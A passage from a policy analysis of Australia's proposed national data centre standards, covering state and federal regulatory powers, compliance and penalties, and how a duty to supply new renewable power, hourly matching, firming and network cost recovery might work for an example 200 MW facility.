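Putting the duties on the landlord is simpler because there is one company to regulate and one main meter to read. The landlord also chooses the cooling system, which largely determines water use. But the landlord can't control how much electricity the tenants' servers use, and would have to recover the cost of new power through the rent, which existing leases may not allow. A large cloud company can often sign a 15-year contract with a wind farm more easily than its landlord can, because lenders trust it to keep paying.

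A sensible compromise would make the landlord responsible and let it count contracts its tenants have signed. The regulator would then have to check that electricity counted for the landlord was not counted again in the tenant's own climate reporting. Federal greenhouse gas reporting law already deals with a similar problem by making the company with "operational control" of a facility responsible. Operational control means the authority to introduce and carry out the facility's operating, health and safety, and environmental policies. That test would usually point to the landlord, though a tenant that leases and runs a whole building might meet it instead.

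The portfolio threshold could also miss large users that rent their capacity. An AI company could use 200 MW by renting 50 MW from each of four landlords. If the law added up only the capacity each owner has, none of these four buildings would trigger the community and workforce duties. The AI company might still be subject to the separate conditions on training, so two companies in one building could have different obligations to the federal government.

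### What the states control

State and territory governments make most of the decisions about a data centre before it opens. They control planning permission and access to water, and they own or license much of the electricity system. *Gaps in the guardrails of the data centre boom*, by researchers at UNSW and the University of Melbourne, aims to map these powers. According to Climate Control News, it compares federal, state and territory laws and policies with three of the five Expectations, which cover the national interest, the energy transition and water.

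This method shows where a voluntary federal expectation has no counterpart in law. It can't show how well officials apply existing rules or how much harm the gaps have caused, and it is imprecise because the Expectations contain no numbers. But it is a reasonable way to find out what the national standards would add, because those standards are meant to turn the Expectations into law.

The researchers found that the rules depend heavily on how each jurisdiction classifies a data centre. The table combines their findings with law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of approval routes.

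| Jurisdiction | How planning law treats data centres | What is missing or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Generally "state significant development" above 15 MW of total power consumption, with an environmental impact statement | Details of a new law on network costs |
| Victoria | "Utility installations", allowed in many zones; major proposals commonly go to ministerial assessment | How the state's own plan will fit with the national standards |
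| Queensland | State-led assessment planned | Which projects will qualify and what role councils will keep |
| Western Australia | Can count as "warehouses" | No binding statewide sustainability framework for data centres |
| South Australia | Approval through an essential infrastructure pathway; some applications need advice on water supply | Dedicated legislation proposed |
| Tasmania | Draft expectations on renewables and location | Details of a community benefit fund |
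| Australian Capital Territory | A separate land use, generally kept away from housing | A clearer framework expected in 2027 |
| Northern Territory | General planning and environmental law | No specific framework identified |

New South Wales starts detailed assessment at 15 MW, half the proposed national threshold of 30 MW. A 29 MW site would have no duties under the national standards but would still generally need an environmental impact statement there. In Western Australia, planners could treat the same building much like a storage shed, according to Sonia Qadir, one of the researchers. The national standards would narrow this difference only for sites of 30 MW or more, because their federal duties would not depend on how a state classified them.

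Strict rules also depend on officials following them. The Point's *Developer's legal threat saw NSW officials bypass consultation on data centre development* reported in September that a Senate inquiry had heard an allegation that New South Wales planners skipped consultation with key agencies after a developer made a legal threat. The developer wanted to build a data centre with its own gas-fired plant. This is a single untested allegation, and The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns on climate policy, but the allegation matters because New South Wales has some of the most detailed rules. Qadir raised a related concern about fast-track approvals, which can bypass councils and public review altogether.

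The study's most important finding may be that, under existing rules, regulators can do little to judge the combined strain that several big sites put on one local grid or water source. The proposed tiers would not solve this. Suppose five companies each build a 90 MW data centre in the same part of western Sydney. Together they would draw 450 MW, but each would stay in the lower tier, and the portfolio rule would not apply because the owners are different. Only a planning authority or network company that looked at the whole area would see the combined load.

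The researchers want the national standards to apply to future expansions, including those at data centres approved before the standards begin. This would cover more than a rule for new sites only, but would not by itself cover a large approved project that opens at its original size. They also want the standards to be a minimum that states can strengthen. The energy ministers had accepted that principle in July, PV Tech reported.

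### What powers the Commonwealth has

The Constitution lists the subjects on which the federal parliament can make laws. Electricity, land use and the environment are not on the list, so the government has to base the standards on other powers.

The corporations power, which Albanese has said the government will use, is the strongest constitutional basis for the standards. In the 2006 Work Choices case, the High Court upheld a national workplace law that relied mainly on this power, even though the states had run their own industrial relations systems for about a century. The majority accepted that parliament could regulate a corporation's activities and business relationships quite broadly. By the same reasoning, a law that requires a data centre company to underwrite power, limit its water use or publish data would probably survive a challenge.

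The corporations power covers foreign corporations and Australian trading or financial corporations, which include nearly every commercial developer. It doesn't cover a state government department that runs its own servers, though few departments are likely to need 30 MW. State-owned companies can be trading corporations, as the High Court found for Queensland Rail in 2015, so public ownership would not necessarily exempt Queensland's electricity companies. But the Commonwealth can't use its powers to seriously impair a state's ability to function as a government. A duty on private data centre companies is unlikely to do that, while an order about how a state runs its power stations would be more likely to.

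The external affairs power might support the renewables requirement, because it lets parliament make laws to carry out treaties. The High Court relied partly on this power in 1983 when it upheld a federal law that stopped Tasmania from building a dam in a World Heritage area. The government could argue that a renewables rule helps carry out the Paris Agreement on climate change. The power would be less useful for the workforce duties, which have little to do with any climate treaty.

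Under section 109 of the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. This is a good reason to put the main duties in a federal act and not only in the National Electricity Rules. The law behind those rules applies in each state as that state's own law, so a state parliament can change how it operates locally. For example, Reid and colleagues note that New South Wales's August bill on network costs would let the state depart from the national rules on network pricing and access. Queensland could try the same approach with a national rule on renewables, but not with a federal act.

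The Commonwealth would still have trouble if it relied on the states to enforce the standards. It can override inconsistent state laws, but it has much less power to make unwilling state officials administer a federal scheme. A federal agency would therefore have to be able to enforce the standards alone in at least some states.

### What "complement, not duplicate" would mean for a developer

The consultation paper from PM&C repeats the August promise that the framework will complement state approvals, not duplicate them. But Gilbert + Tobin describe it as a replacement for the current piecemeal approach, with a streamlined process for checking compliance. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because the framework can't both replace state approvals and leave them in place.

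A foreign company building the example facility in western Sydney would need state planning approval, including an environmental impact statement, and a connection agreement with the network company. It might also need foreign investment approval and, if the land contained a threatened species, federal environmental approval. The national standards would apply in addition to these requirements. At best, avoiding duplication could mean that the company proves each fact only once. For instance, if New South Wales had already checked the company's plan to use recycled water, the federal regulator could accept that finding instead of asking for a second study.

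New South Wales also plans to offer developers faster planning pathways in return for new compliance obligations, according to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth. A developer could use one power contract to qualify under both the state and federal schemes if the two governments accept the same evidence, but it might need two contracts if they define "new renewable supply" differently.

In Victoria, for example, which has more than 50 data centres, federal and state roles could overlap considerably. The Victorian Government's *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026) came out in September, the same month as the federal consultation paper. The state supports the national standards, but its plan has its own sections on location and local impact, new energy supply, drinking water, and jobs and skills, which are nearly the same topics as in the federal paper. Some duplication is therefore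 likely unless the two governments agree on which one checks what.

The right of states to set stricter rules adds to this problem. The federal act would have to include a clause preserving those rules. They would benefit residents of dry regions, but developers could still face eight versions of the same duty. A national minimum prevents states from competing by weakening their rules, which was Bowen's main concern, but it does much less to give investors a single set of rules.

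### Where the government could check compliance

A developer needs several approvals, and the body granting each one could refuse or delay a project that does not meet the standards. No single approval covers every data centre.

Grid connection is probably the most powerful way to enforce the rules. A site that needs the grid can't operate without a connection, and regulators already use the connection process to impose technical conditions. Energy-Storage.news' *Australia moves to legislate net-generator requirement for large-scale data centres* notes that in March 2026 the AEMC proposed requiring large data centres to stay connected during grid faults, because a sudden loss of hundreds of megawatts can make a disturbance worse. Regulators could use the same process to impose a condition about power supply. However, the AEMC's rules do not apply in Western Australia, and a gas-powered site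 such as the one proposed near Darwin might never connect to a grid.

A connection check also happens too early to prove much, because the company can show a signed contract for a wind farm that may not exist yet. The energy duty lasts as long as the site operates, so someone has to keep checking. AEMC's *Data centre energy obligation* (2026), its July advice to energy ministers, offers a way to do this by registering large data centres in the electricity market. Generators and retailers already have to register, and the Australian Energy Regulator can take them to court if they break the rules. Registration would bring data centres under a regulator's ongoing oversight, though again only in the eastern market.

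Foreign investment review would cover many of the largest developers, because they are American or have other foreign owners. The federal treasurer can block an investment that is against the national interest or approve it with conditions, which the government could use before the standards become law. But these conditions would not apply to Australian-owned companies, and a foreign company that expands on land it already owns may not need new approval. The treasurer also negotiates conditions case by case and usually does not publish them, so residents would struggle to find out what a company had promised.

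A project needs federal environmental approval only if it is likely to have a significant effect on something that federal law protects, such as a threatened species or an important wetland. High electricity use alone does not trigger this requirement, so a data centre on an old industrial site may not need federal environmental approval. The federal government also wants to share the approval work with the states. The Queenslander's *Environment ministers meet to thrash out standards* (2026) reported that the government had set the states a new deadline to agree to environmental approval standards. If that leads to states handling more federal approvals, federal officials would review fewer projects themselves.

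Federal clearance alone may not be enough for a data centre to go ahead. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026) reported that the Western Downs Digital Park in Queensland, which has Anthropic's backing, passed its federal check on 25 November. The project still needed a decision from the local council, and the national standards would not remove that step.

| Checkpoint | Who decides | Main gap |
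|---|---|---|
| Planning approval | State, territory or council | Rules differ widely |
| Grid connection | Network company, under the National Electricity Rules in the east | Misses off-grid sites; happens before the site operates |
| Market registration | Energy market bodies | Eastern grid only |
| Foreign investment review | Federal treasurer | Misses Australian-owned companies and some expansions |
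| Federal environmental approval | Federal environment minister | Applies only if a project threatens something federal law protects |
| Annual compliance check | A federal regulator | No power to stop a site before it opens, unless the law adds a permit |

An annual check suits the energy duty best because the duty is an amount of energy that can be measured over a year. The government would not need a new agency for this, since the Clean Energy Regulator already runs national schemes in which companies use certificates to prove they have bought renewable electricity. PV Tech reports that the energy ministers plan to use a guarantee-of-origin scheme, which certifies where electricity came from, to help show compliance. The Office of AI is less suited to the job because checking electricity certificates or water meters is very different from coordinating the design of the standards.

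Using existing agencies would also fit the advice of the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the commission wants the government to try existing legal frameworks before it passes laws specific to AI. The firm's article also reports an industry complaint that, without transparent and consistent benchmarks, operators and investors can't tell how compliance with the Expectations will be measured. That complaint applies even more strongly to a mandatory rule. A court can decide whether a company supplied 1.4 TWh, but it would struggle to decide whether the company had "minimised" its water use unless the law set a limit.

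### What penalties might work

Neither the July media release nor the August communiqué sets a penalty. The usual last resort in electricity regulation is cutting off the power, but a regulator would be reluctant to do that to a data centre that hospitals and banks rely on, and operators would know it. Once a site is open, enforcement will probably have to rely mostly on financial penalties.

A fixed fine might be too small. A company that could save tens of millions of dollars a year by not contracting for new power might treat a fine of A$1 million as a cost of doing business. The existing Renewable Energy Target avoids this by charging for each missing unit. Electricity retailers must hand in certificates for renewable power, and a retailer that falls too far short pays A$65 for each megawatt-hour missing. If the same charge applied to the example facility and it supplied no new power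 at all, it would owe:

1,401,600 MWh × A$65 = about A$91 million a year

A charge per megawatt-hour rises with the size of the site and its shortfall, but it also caps what a company would spend to comply. If new renewable power costs more than the charge, a company may pay the charge instead. The retailer ERM Power did this for 2016, when it paid about A$123 million instead of handing in all its certificates. If data centres did the same, the charge would raise money without adding any power to the grid, and households would still have to compete with them for electricity.

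The national electricity laws offer a stricter model. For the most serious breaches by a company, the maximum penalty is the greater of about A$10 million before indexation and three times the benefit the company gained. If the court can't work out the benefit, 10% of the company's annual turnover replaces the second figure. A penalty based on the benefit can remove the incentive to pay the fine and keep breaking the rules, but the regulator must first win a court case, which can take years.

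The most practical sanction may be to limit an operator's growth. Since operators fill their sites over several years, a regulator could release grid capacity in stages and approve later stages only once the promised power plant was running. The example facility might get its first 50 MW after signing a contract and the other 150 MW once the wind or solar farm was supplying electricity. An operator that fell behind could keep serving existing customers but couldn't add new ones. This would work only if the law gave someone authority over capacity that a network company had already promised, and if it covered later expansions as well as new sites.

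## How the duty to supply new power would work

Data centres would have to put "at least as much energy into the grid" as they take from it, according to a summary by the law firm Maddocks. A site that returned exactly what it used would comply. The commitment is therefore weaker than Albanese's phrase "net-generators, not net-users", which suggests that a data centre would have to produce more electricity than it uses. Few operators would generate the power themselves, and most would pay for a wind or solar farm elsewhere on the grid.

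An operator would have to measure the site's annual electricity use, contract or build enough new supply to cover it, prove that the supply is new, match it to the times when the site uses power, and make up any shortfall. The July 2026 advice that energy ministers commissioned from the AEMC contains the most detailed design for these steps. The AEMC calls its analysis preliminary, and governments could still choose a different design.

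### How much new plant one data centre needs

The example facility uses 1,401,600 MWh a year, an average of 160 MW at every hour. A wind or solar farm that produces the same amount must be much larger than 160 MW because it rarely runs at full output. Its capacity factor is its average output divided by its maximum. At 25% for solar and 35% for wind, the example facility needs:

160 MW ÷ 0.25 = 640 MW of solar

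160 MW ÷ 0.35 = 457 MW of wind

Real capacity factors vary with the site. GenCost, the annual cost report from the national science agency CSIRO, has used ranges of 19% to 32% for large solar farms and 29% to 48% for onshore wind farms.

| Plant | Poor site | Middling site | Very good site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 842 MW (19%) | 640 MW (25%) | 500 MW (32%) |
| Wind | 552 MW (29%) | 457 MW (35%) | 333 MW (48%) |

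A plant can also lose output it could have produced, for example when power lines are full or the market price falls below zero. The AEMC cites an estimate by the Carbon Zero Initiative that regional New South Wales lost 29% of its installed wind and solar capacity in 2025 to network limits, market conditions and line losses. If the solar farm lost 29% of its output this way, the example facility would need about 900 MW of panels instead of 640 MW.

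Under the AEMC's design, a data centre would account each year for the electricity it actually used the year before, so a half-empty site would have to supply less new power. At 50% use, the example facility would need 400 MW of solar.

### The options the AEMC considered

Ministers gave the AEMC four objectives. Data centres should invest in new renewable generation in their own state, bring enough firming that other consumers are no worse off, operate flexibly, and locate where they need fewer new power lines. The commission consulted more than 50 organisations and looked at rules in eight overseas jurisdictions. It then judged each option by how much new renewable power, firming and flexibility it would deliver, how it would affect the electricity market, investment and other customers' costs, and how quickly a regulator could implement and enforce it.

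| Option | AEMC's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates from new renewable plants | Recommended | Uses an existing scheme and can grow with each site |
| Contracts for firm supply | Recommended | Covers hours when renewables produce little |
| Registration in the electricity market | Recommended | Lets regulators see and enforce what sites do |
| Easier connection for flexible sites or those next to power plants | Recommended | Developers value speed |
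| A direct duty to build plants or sign long-term contracts | Rejected | Data centres warned of higher costs and slower construction |
| State planning rules | Rejected | Slow, and different in each state |
| The existing reliability duty on retailers | Rejected | Applies only when the market operator forecasts a shortage |
| Contracts from a planned national underwriting scheme | Rejected as the only route | Resale contracts would not appear until the mid-2030s |
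| Compulsory market participation and flexibility | Rejected | Hard to enforce, and many sites have little flexibility |
| No new rules | Rejected | Less likely to meet ministers' objectives |

The rejection of a direct duty matters most, because Albanese had promised that data centres would underwrite new supply. Under the AEMC's first recommendation, an operator could instead buy certificates year by year from plants that others had financed.

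The commission argues that demand for certificates would raise their price until new plants became worth building. It cites the Renewable Energy Target, under which retailers' need for certificates helped to finance wind and solar farms. This is a reasonable precedent, but lenders prefer a 15-year contract to a forecast of certificate prices. The Clean Energy Council's *Powering the digital economy* (2026) therefore proposes a commitment to new renewable power with firming, through a contract or direct investment, with certificates covering the remainder. The council represents renewable energy companies, which would benefit from long contracts but also have experience of persuading banks to lend.

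Hannam (2026) reported in *Giant loophole* that renewable developers also disagree among themselves over how to treat certificates in powering data centres.

### What counts as new supply

A plant is additional in the strict sense if nobody would have built it without the data centre's commitment. The Climate Council uses this test in its *Submission* to a Senate inquiry, where it asks for renewable energy and firming "beyond what would have been built without the industry's demand and support".

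The AEMC proposes a looser test. Any renewable or firming project that has not reached financial close, the point at which investors and lenders commit their money, could count as additional. This includes projects that have already won support from the Capacity Investment Scheme, through which the federal government guarantees part of a plant's revenue. The data centre would not have to prove that the project depended on its investment.

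The example facility could pass the AEMC's test whether or not its certificate purchases added to supply. If it buys certificates from a 640 MW solar farm that had no other way to get finance, demand and supply both rise by 1.4 TWh a year. If it buys them from a farm that had a federal revenue guarantee and would have gone ahead anyway, demand still rises by 1.4 TWh a year, but the purchase adds no supply, and households compete with the data centre for the existing power.

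The commission has good practical reasons for its choice. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular solar farm without one buyer, and a developer can always say that the project depended on the last contract. The commission also found that many new projects fall short of the revenue they need, so a modest payment for certificates could be enough to get some of them built. But the looser test would work much better if the federal government bought more renewable capacity whenever data centres used plants from its scheme, because otherwise private money could replace public money.

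How much of a site's use must come from new supply is also undecided. In theory, the AEMC would calculate the supply gap that each data centre creates and make the operator fill it, but it considers this too complex and uncertain. It suggests that a fixed percentage, such as 70%, would be simpler. For the example facility, 70% is 981,120 MWh a year, or the output of 448 MW of solar. That is 420,480 MWh a year less than the operator would have to supply under Albanese's promise that data centres will put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out.

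The AEMC and ministers also differ on location. Ministers wanted local plants, but the AEMC would rather let operators buy from the cheapest suitable plant, wherever it is. A Sydney data centre might get cheaper solar power from Queensland, but the lines between the states can fill up just when New South Wales is short of power. The AEMC would therefore give interstate contracts less credit for reliability, which seems better than banning them outright.

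### Proving supply with certificates

Australia already has a suitable certificate, the Renewable Electricity Guarantee of Origin (REGO). Each represents a megawatt-hour of renewable electricity and can record which plant produced it and when. A wind farm would create a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generated and sell the certificate with or without the electricity. The data centre would surrender the certificate to the Clean Energy Regulator so that nobody else could use it. The example facility would need 1,401,600 certificates a year to match all the electricity it uses.

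The scheme began in November 2025, but the market is almost untested. According to the Australian Energy Council's *Will data centres give REGOs life?* (2026), only one company had registered any certificates after nine months. The older Large-scale Generation Certificates will continue alongside the new ones until 2030. A compulsory duty on data centres would create much more demand for certificates, but prices would be hard to predict for the first few years.

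A certificate register prevents the simplest kind of double counting, in which two buyers use the same certificate. Other kinds need their own rules. A plant must not earn both an old and a new certificate for the same megawatt-hour. A wind farm that sells its certificates to a data centre must not tell another customer that it is supplying them with renewable power. A landlord and its tenant should not both claim the same purchase.

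Batteries make the accounting harder. *Concept Paper Energy Storage*, a policy paper for the REGO rules, notes that the older renewable target does not certify electricity from storage. Suppose a battery takes in 753 MWh of solar electricity at midday, loses 15% and returns 640 MWh in the evening. A sound scheme would cancel 753 midday certificates and create 640 evening ones. If it left the midday certificates in circulation, buyers could claim 1,393 MWh from a solar farm that had produced 753.

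The AEMC's assessment criteria include whether a scheme risks double counting or weak additionality. The commission rates its certificate proposal well on compliance because the existing scheme already has audit and verification procedures. Those procedures can verify that a wind farm produced a megawatt-hour, but not that it was built because of the data centre.

### Why a yearly balance leaves the night uncovered

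Annual matching compares a year's use with a year's supply and ignores the time of day. This example assumes, for simplicity, that the 640 MW solar farm produces evenly from 7am to 5pm. On an average day it generates 3,840 MWh, as much as the example facility uses in 24 hours. The data centre uses only 1,600 MWh of this during those hours, and the other 2,240 MWh goes to other customers. From 5pm to 7am, the data centre draws 2,240 MWh from other sources on the grid, which still include a lot of coal power at night.

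Hourly matching would count only the electricity the solar farm produced in the same hour the data centre used it. On that basis, the farm covers 42% of the data centre's use. A mix of solar and wind covers more because wind farms also produce at night.

The AEMC recommends an option between the two, in which each certificate would be marked with a period, such as peak or off-peak. The data centre would have to match its use in each period with certificates from that period. The table shows how much of the example facility's use would count as covered on an average day, assuming steady wind.

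| Matching rule | 640 MW of solar | 320 MW of solar and 229 MW of wind |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 100% | 100% |
| Two periods: 7am to 10pm, and overnight | 63% | 81% |
| Three periods: 7am to 5pm, 5pm to 10pm, and overnight | 42% | 71% |
| Every hour | 42% | 71% |

How the law divides the day is therefore very important. A long peak period from 7am to 10pm would let midday solar count towards the dinner-time peak, when the grid has the least power to spare. A separate evening period would prevent this and, on an average day, give the same result as hourly matching. The commission has deferred defining the periods.

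Even well-chosen periods can't account for bad weather or the seasons if the operator adds up certificates over a whole year. Surplus wind power from a night in September could offset a shortage on a still night in June. In southern Australia, a solar farm can produce less than half as much in midwinter as in midsummer, so a surplus in January could offset a shortage in July. Hourly matching would reveal both shortages.

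The AEMC rejects hourly matching as unnecessarily complex and costly, and says it would delay the policy. The certificates pose little obstacle to hourly matching. When the federal energy department, DCCEEW, designed them, it proposed a time stamp that would let buyers match their use by the hour, though the organisations it consulted disagreed about making the stamp compulsory. Finding plants that can cover every hour is harder. Reid and colleagues list the matching interval among the questions still open, and warn that changing it later could force companies to add capacity to plants they had already sized under the old method.

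### What it would take to fill one evening

From 5pm to 9pm, the example facility uses 640 MWh (160 MW × 4 hours). A battery that can deliver 160 MW for four hours would cover this if it started fully charged. A 160 MW gas turbine running for those four hours would also cover it.

New South Wales has proposed a similar figure, which Corrs Chambers Westgarth give as 25% of generation capacity for four hours, lasting at least ten years. If a data centre must bring this much firming, a 640 MW solar farm would need 160 MW for four hours and a 457 MW wind farm would need 114 MW, although the data centre's evening demand would be the same in both cases.

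Covering the whole 14 hours from 5pm to 7am would take 2,240 MWh of storage. This is a large battery but a realistic one, since Neoen's battery at Collie in Western Australia has the same capacity. With losses of 15%, the operator would also need about 66 MW of extra solar panels to charge it. With the mix of wind and solar in the table, a battery half the size would be enough on an average night.

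Several days in a row with little wind or sun are much harder to cover. If wind and solar output fell close to zero for three days, the data centre would need 11,520 MWh, 18 times as much as for one evening. A battery of that size would sit idle for most of the year, because such a gap might happen only once or twice. Pumped hydro or gas is more practical for these long gaps, and a site that can postpone some of its computing needs less of either.

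Certificates alone do not guarantee supply that operators can call on when they need it, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia advances data centre energy policy on three fronts* (2026). The AEMC therefore recommends a second duty, under which a data centre would have to show the Australian Energy Regulator that it had enough "firm" contracts to cover its expected demand. Some of those contracts would have to be with new plants or storage.

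A contract is firm if the seller has to deliver, or compensate the buyer, when power is scarce. A contract for whatever a solar farm produces would get little credit, while a fixed-volume contract would get more because the seller bears the cost of any shortfall. An operator could also rent the use of a battery or buy a "cap", under which the seller pays the difference when the wholesale price goes above A$300 per megawatt-hour. Companies that sell caps usually want a plant that can run when prices are that high. But an operator could not rely only on caps bought on an exchange, because nobody can trace them to a particular new plant.

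The regulator would check these contracts every one to three years and could ignore or discount diesel generators kept only for emergencies. A data centre with too little firm supply could be fined and be among the first to lose power in a shortage. Hannam (2026) reported in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* that Bowen has since proposed market rule changes with a similar threat.

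### Gas and the "loophole"

The AEMC would require certificates from renewable plants for generation, but data centres could use gas for firming. Its definition of firming is technology-neutral and includes reductions in demand and open-cycle gas turbines, which can start quickly but burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than the most efficient gas plants. Ministers could exclude particular technologies.

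Under Bowen's formula of "100% renewables backed by firming", a data centre could therefore buy enough solar certificates to cover a year's electricity use and still run on gas every night. Gas could be a minor backup or a large new source of emissions, depending on how often the plant runs. The table uses assumed rates of about 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for an open-cycle turbine and 0.4 for a more efficient plant that runs all the time. It leaves out methane leaks from gas production.

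| Use of gas at the example facility | Gas power per year | Carbon dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|
| Backup for 5% of hours | 70,080 MWh | 42,000 tonnes |
| Four hours every evening | 233,600 MWh | 140,000 tonnes |
| Fourteen hours every night | 817,600 MWh | 490,000 tonnes |
| All hours, in a more efficient plant | 1,401,600 MWh | 560,000 tonnes |

The argument continued after the government's September consultation paper. PM&C put the energy requirements under the heading "Make a positive contribution to Australia's energy transition", which is much less definite than Bowen's wording. The "massive loophole" criticism that Hannam reported applied to the government's plans to limit emissions and waste as well as to the renewables rule.

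In a law firm note, Mansour and colleagues described the federal position after National Cabinet as "energy-agnostic". That probably goes too far, because they wrote a day before Bowen explained how narrow the exception would be. The description fits firming much better than generation.

The strongest argument for allowing gas is reliability. A turbine with a secure fuel supply can run through three still days, which a four-hour battery can't. A ban could lead operators to buy batteries they rarely use, or to depend on other customers' gas plants when their own supply runs out. Gas firming also has support outside Queensland and the Northern Territory. In November, Hannam (2026) reported in *Energy minister for Australia's most renewable state says he's "absolutely fine"* that another state minister accepted data centres that used gas in this way.

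Supporters of technology neutrality argue that the government should specify the service and let companies find the cheapest way to provide it. That works well for firming, where the service is power at a particular time, but less well for generation while Australia has no general limit on electricity emissions.

An annual limit on each site's gas power would address most of the reliability argument while still preventing routine use. With a limit of 5% of its annual electricity, the example facility could run entirely on gas for about 18 days a year, enough for several long periods of poor weather. Hourly matching would have a similar effect, since gas power would earn no renewable certificates.

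A more serious gap could come from generation behind the meter, on the data centre's own side of its grid connection. The AEMC would let on-site generation and storage reduce the number of certificates a site owes, but it refers in some places to renewable generation and in others simply to generation. If gas counted, a 100 MW plant that ran all year would cut the example facility's obligation by 876,000 MWh, or 63%, without any new renewable power. The bill could close this gap by basing the duty on all the electricity the site uses, not only what it takes from the grid.

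### Whether hourly matching cuts emissions

The best-known Australian modelling compares new renewable supply with no matching at all. The consultancy Baringa did the modelling for the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a federal clean energy investor, which announced the results in *Data centre boom to reshape Australia's energy future* (2025). According to the Clean Energy Council, emissions across the eastern grid would be 14% higher in 2035 if new renewable plants did not match the growth in data centre demand. Wholesale prices would be 26% higher in New South Wales and 23% higher in Victoria.

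Analysts quoted in *Bowen test* (Hannam 2026) warned that a single proposed data centre, costing over A$30 billion, could take up to a fifth of its state's grid supply unless it was required to provide its own renewable power.

These results support a duty to bring new supply, but they don't show whether that supply must match the facility's demand hour by hour. That depends on what the solar farm's midday surplus displaces. In the example, the solar farm produces a surplus of 2,240 MWh by day, and the facility draws 2,240 MWh from the grid at night. If the night-time power comes from coal, which emits about 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and the surplus displaces the same amount of coal power during the day, the emissions avoided equal those produced at night. If half the surplus instead displaces power from other solar farms, emissions rise by about 1,000 tonnes a day, or 368,000 tonnes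 a year. As more solar power joins the grid, the surplus becomes more likely to displace other solar power.

Research on American grids has found similar results. Xu and colleagues at Princeton University modelled different ways for companies to buy clean power in *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies* (2024). Annual matching had very little effect on long-run emissions, because companies mostly bought from cheap wind and solar farms that would have gone ahead anyway. Hourly matching cost considerably more, but it cut emissions substantially and led companies to invest in long-duration storage and clean plants that can run at any time.

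But the result depends on what the modellers assume about additionality. *The influence of additionality and time-matching requirements on the emissions from grid-connected hydrogen production* (Giovanniello and colleagues, 2024) covers hydrogen plants, which also use large amounts of electricity. Annual matching led to high emissions when the hydrogen producers' wind and solar farms could replace farms that others would have built, but it could keep emissions low when the producers' farms had to be built in addition to those farms.

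This is a problem for the AEMC's design, which combines a loose test of additionality with fairly loose matching. Tightening either would make the other less important. If the government does not want to investigate whether each solar farm would have been built anyway, it has a stronger reason to require a close match in time.

The extra cost need not be very high if the target is slightly below 100%. Riepin and Brown (2022), in *System-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free electricity procurement in Europe*, found that companies could match 90% to 95% of their use by the hour for only a small premium over annual matching. The last few percent were expensive with only wind, solar and batteries, because companies had to build for the worst weeks of the year. None of these three studies models Australia, which is sunnier than most of Europe but has fewer connections to neighbouring grids. They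 do suggest that the government has options between annual matching and a perfect match in every hour. For example, it could start with separate day, evening and night periods, and later require 90% hourly matching from the largest sites.

### Making good a shortfall

A data centre can open well before its power plant. The Clean Energy Council says a co-location site takes 18 to 24 months to build and a hyperscale one takes 24 to 36 months, while new large renewable projects and transmission lines typically take five to ten years or more to plan and deliver. Operators can shorten the wait by choosing a power project that is already approved. They also fill their sites gradually, so they need less power at first.

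The AEMC suggests two ways to manage the gap. For a limited time, a data centre could use certificates from existing plants. It could also postpone part of its duty and surrender more certificates later. If the example facility postponed its entire duty for its first year at full use, it would have to surrender about 2.8 million certificates in the second year.

One year would not be enough for a data centre whose wind or solar farm opened four years late. The data centre would use 5.6 TWh before the farm opened. To replace that electricity with its own over the next four years, the operator would need twice the usual generating capacity, or 1,280 MW of solar instead of 640 MW. The later surplus would still not help the households that had paid higher prices during the shortage.

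*Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later* (Williamson, 2026) reported an estimate from critics that the delay could add A$40 billion to power bills, along with a proposal that data centres should bear that cost. A later article, *Cost to data centres of BYO renewables is "negligible"* (Hannam, 2026), put the increase in household bills without a renewables rule at A$3 billion. The two estimates probably cover different periods or groups of customers, so the difference doesn't mean that either is wrong. Both would depend heavily on how many data centres open and how soon new plants follow.

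The Clean Energy Council proposes a "glide path" for each site. The site would use more certificates in the early years and more power from its own contracted plants later. The operator could choose the sequence, but the site would eventually have to match all its electricity use with new renewable generation. This is sensible if the law also sets a final date. Without one, an operator could keep blaming construction delays and never meet the full requirement.

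The AEMC suggests a high charge for any shortfall that remains after any extension, such as double the market price of each missing certificate. If certificates cost A$20, a site that had none would pay A$40 for each megawatt-hour, or about A$56 million a year for the example facility. Unlike the fixed A$65 charge under the Renewable Energy Target, this charge would rise with the price of certificates, so paying it would always cost more than complying. But it could be too low to matter if certificates were very cheap.

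Parts of the duty might also start at different times. According to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026), the AEMC expects the certificate duty to take about 12 months to set up once governments have settled the reforms, and the registration and connection changes to take 24 to 36 months. The firm-contract duty relies on registration, so the AEMC puts it on the slower timetable too. For a year or two, a new data centre might therefore have to buy renewable certificates without having to show that it had any power for the night. The AEMC also advises against applying the rules to sites that connect before the rules start.

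## Paying for the grid and cutting demand when supply is short

A data centre that matches all its electricity use with new wind and solar power could still raise other people's bills. It might need transmission lines that all customers pay for, keep drawing full power during a shortage, or disconnect from the grid so suddenly that it causes a blackout. Governments and market bodies have proposed separate rules for each of these problems.

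### The connection and the network behind it

The example facility needs a line and a substation to connect it to the nearest suitable point on the grid. It also depends on the shared network upstream, including the high-voltage transmission lines that carry power to a city from distant power stations. In July 2026 Bowen asked the AEMC to change how network companies recover these costs. His request, *Improving cost recovery arrangements in the National Electricity Market* (2026), explains that large users already pay upfront for their own connection but typically contribute no capital to upgrades further upstream. So Albanese's promise that data centres will pay their full share of "connection costs" would change little if it covered only that connection.

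When a network company upgrades the shared network, it normally adds the cost to its regulated asset base, the pool of assets on which the regulator lets it earn a return, and recovers the money over decades. Transmission companies charge local distribution companies, which charge retailers, which charge households. Because the regulator caps each network company's total revenue rather than its prices, the charge per unit of electricity rises if less flows than expected. Network costs are already the largest component of power bills, according to an AEMC (2026) information sheet. Reid and colleagues estimate that they make up 40% to 50% of an industrial customer's bill.

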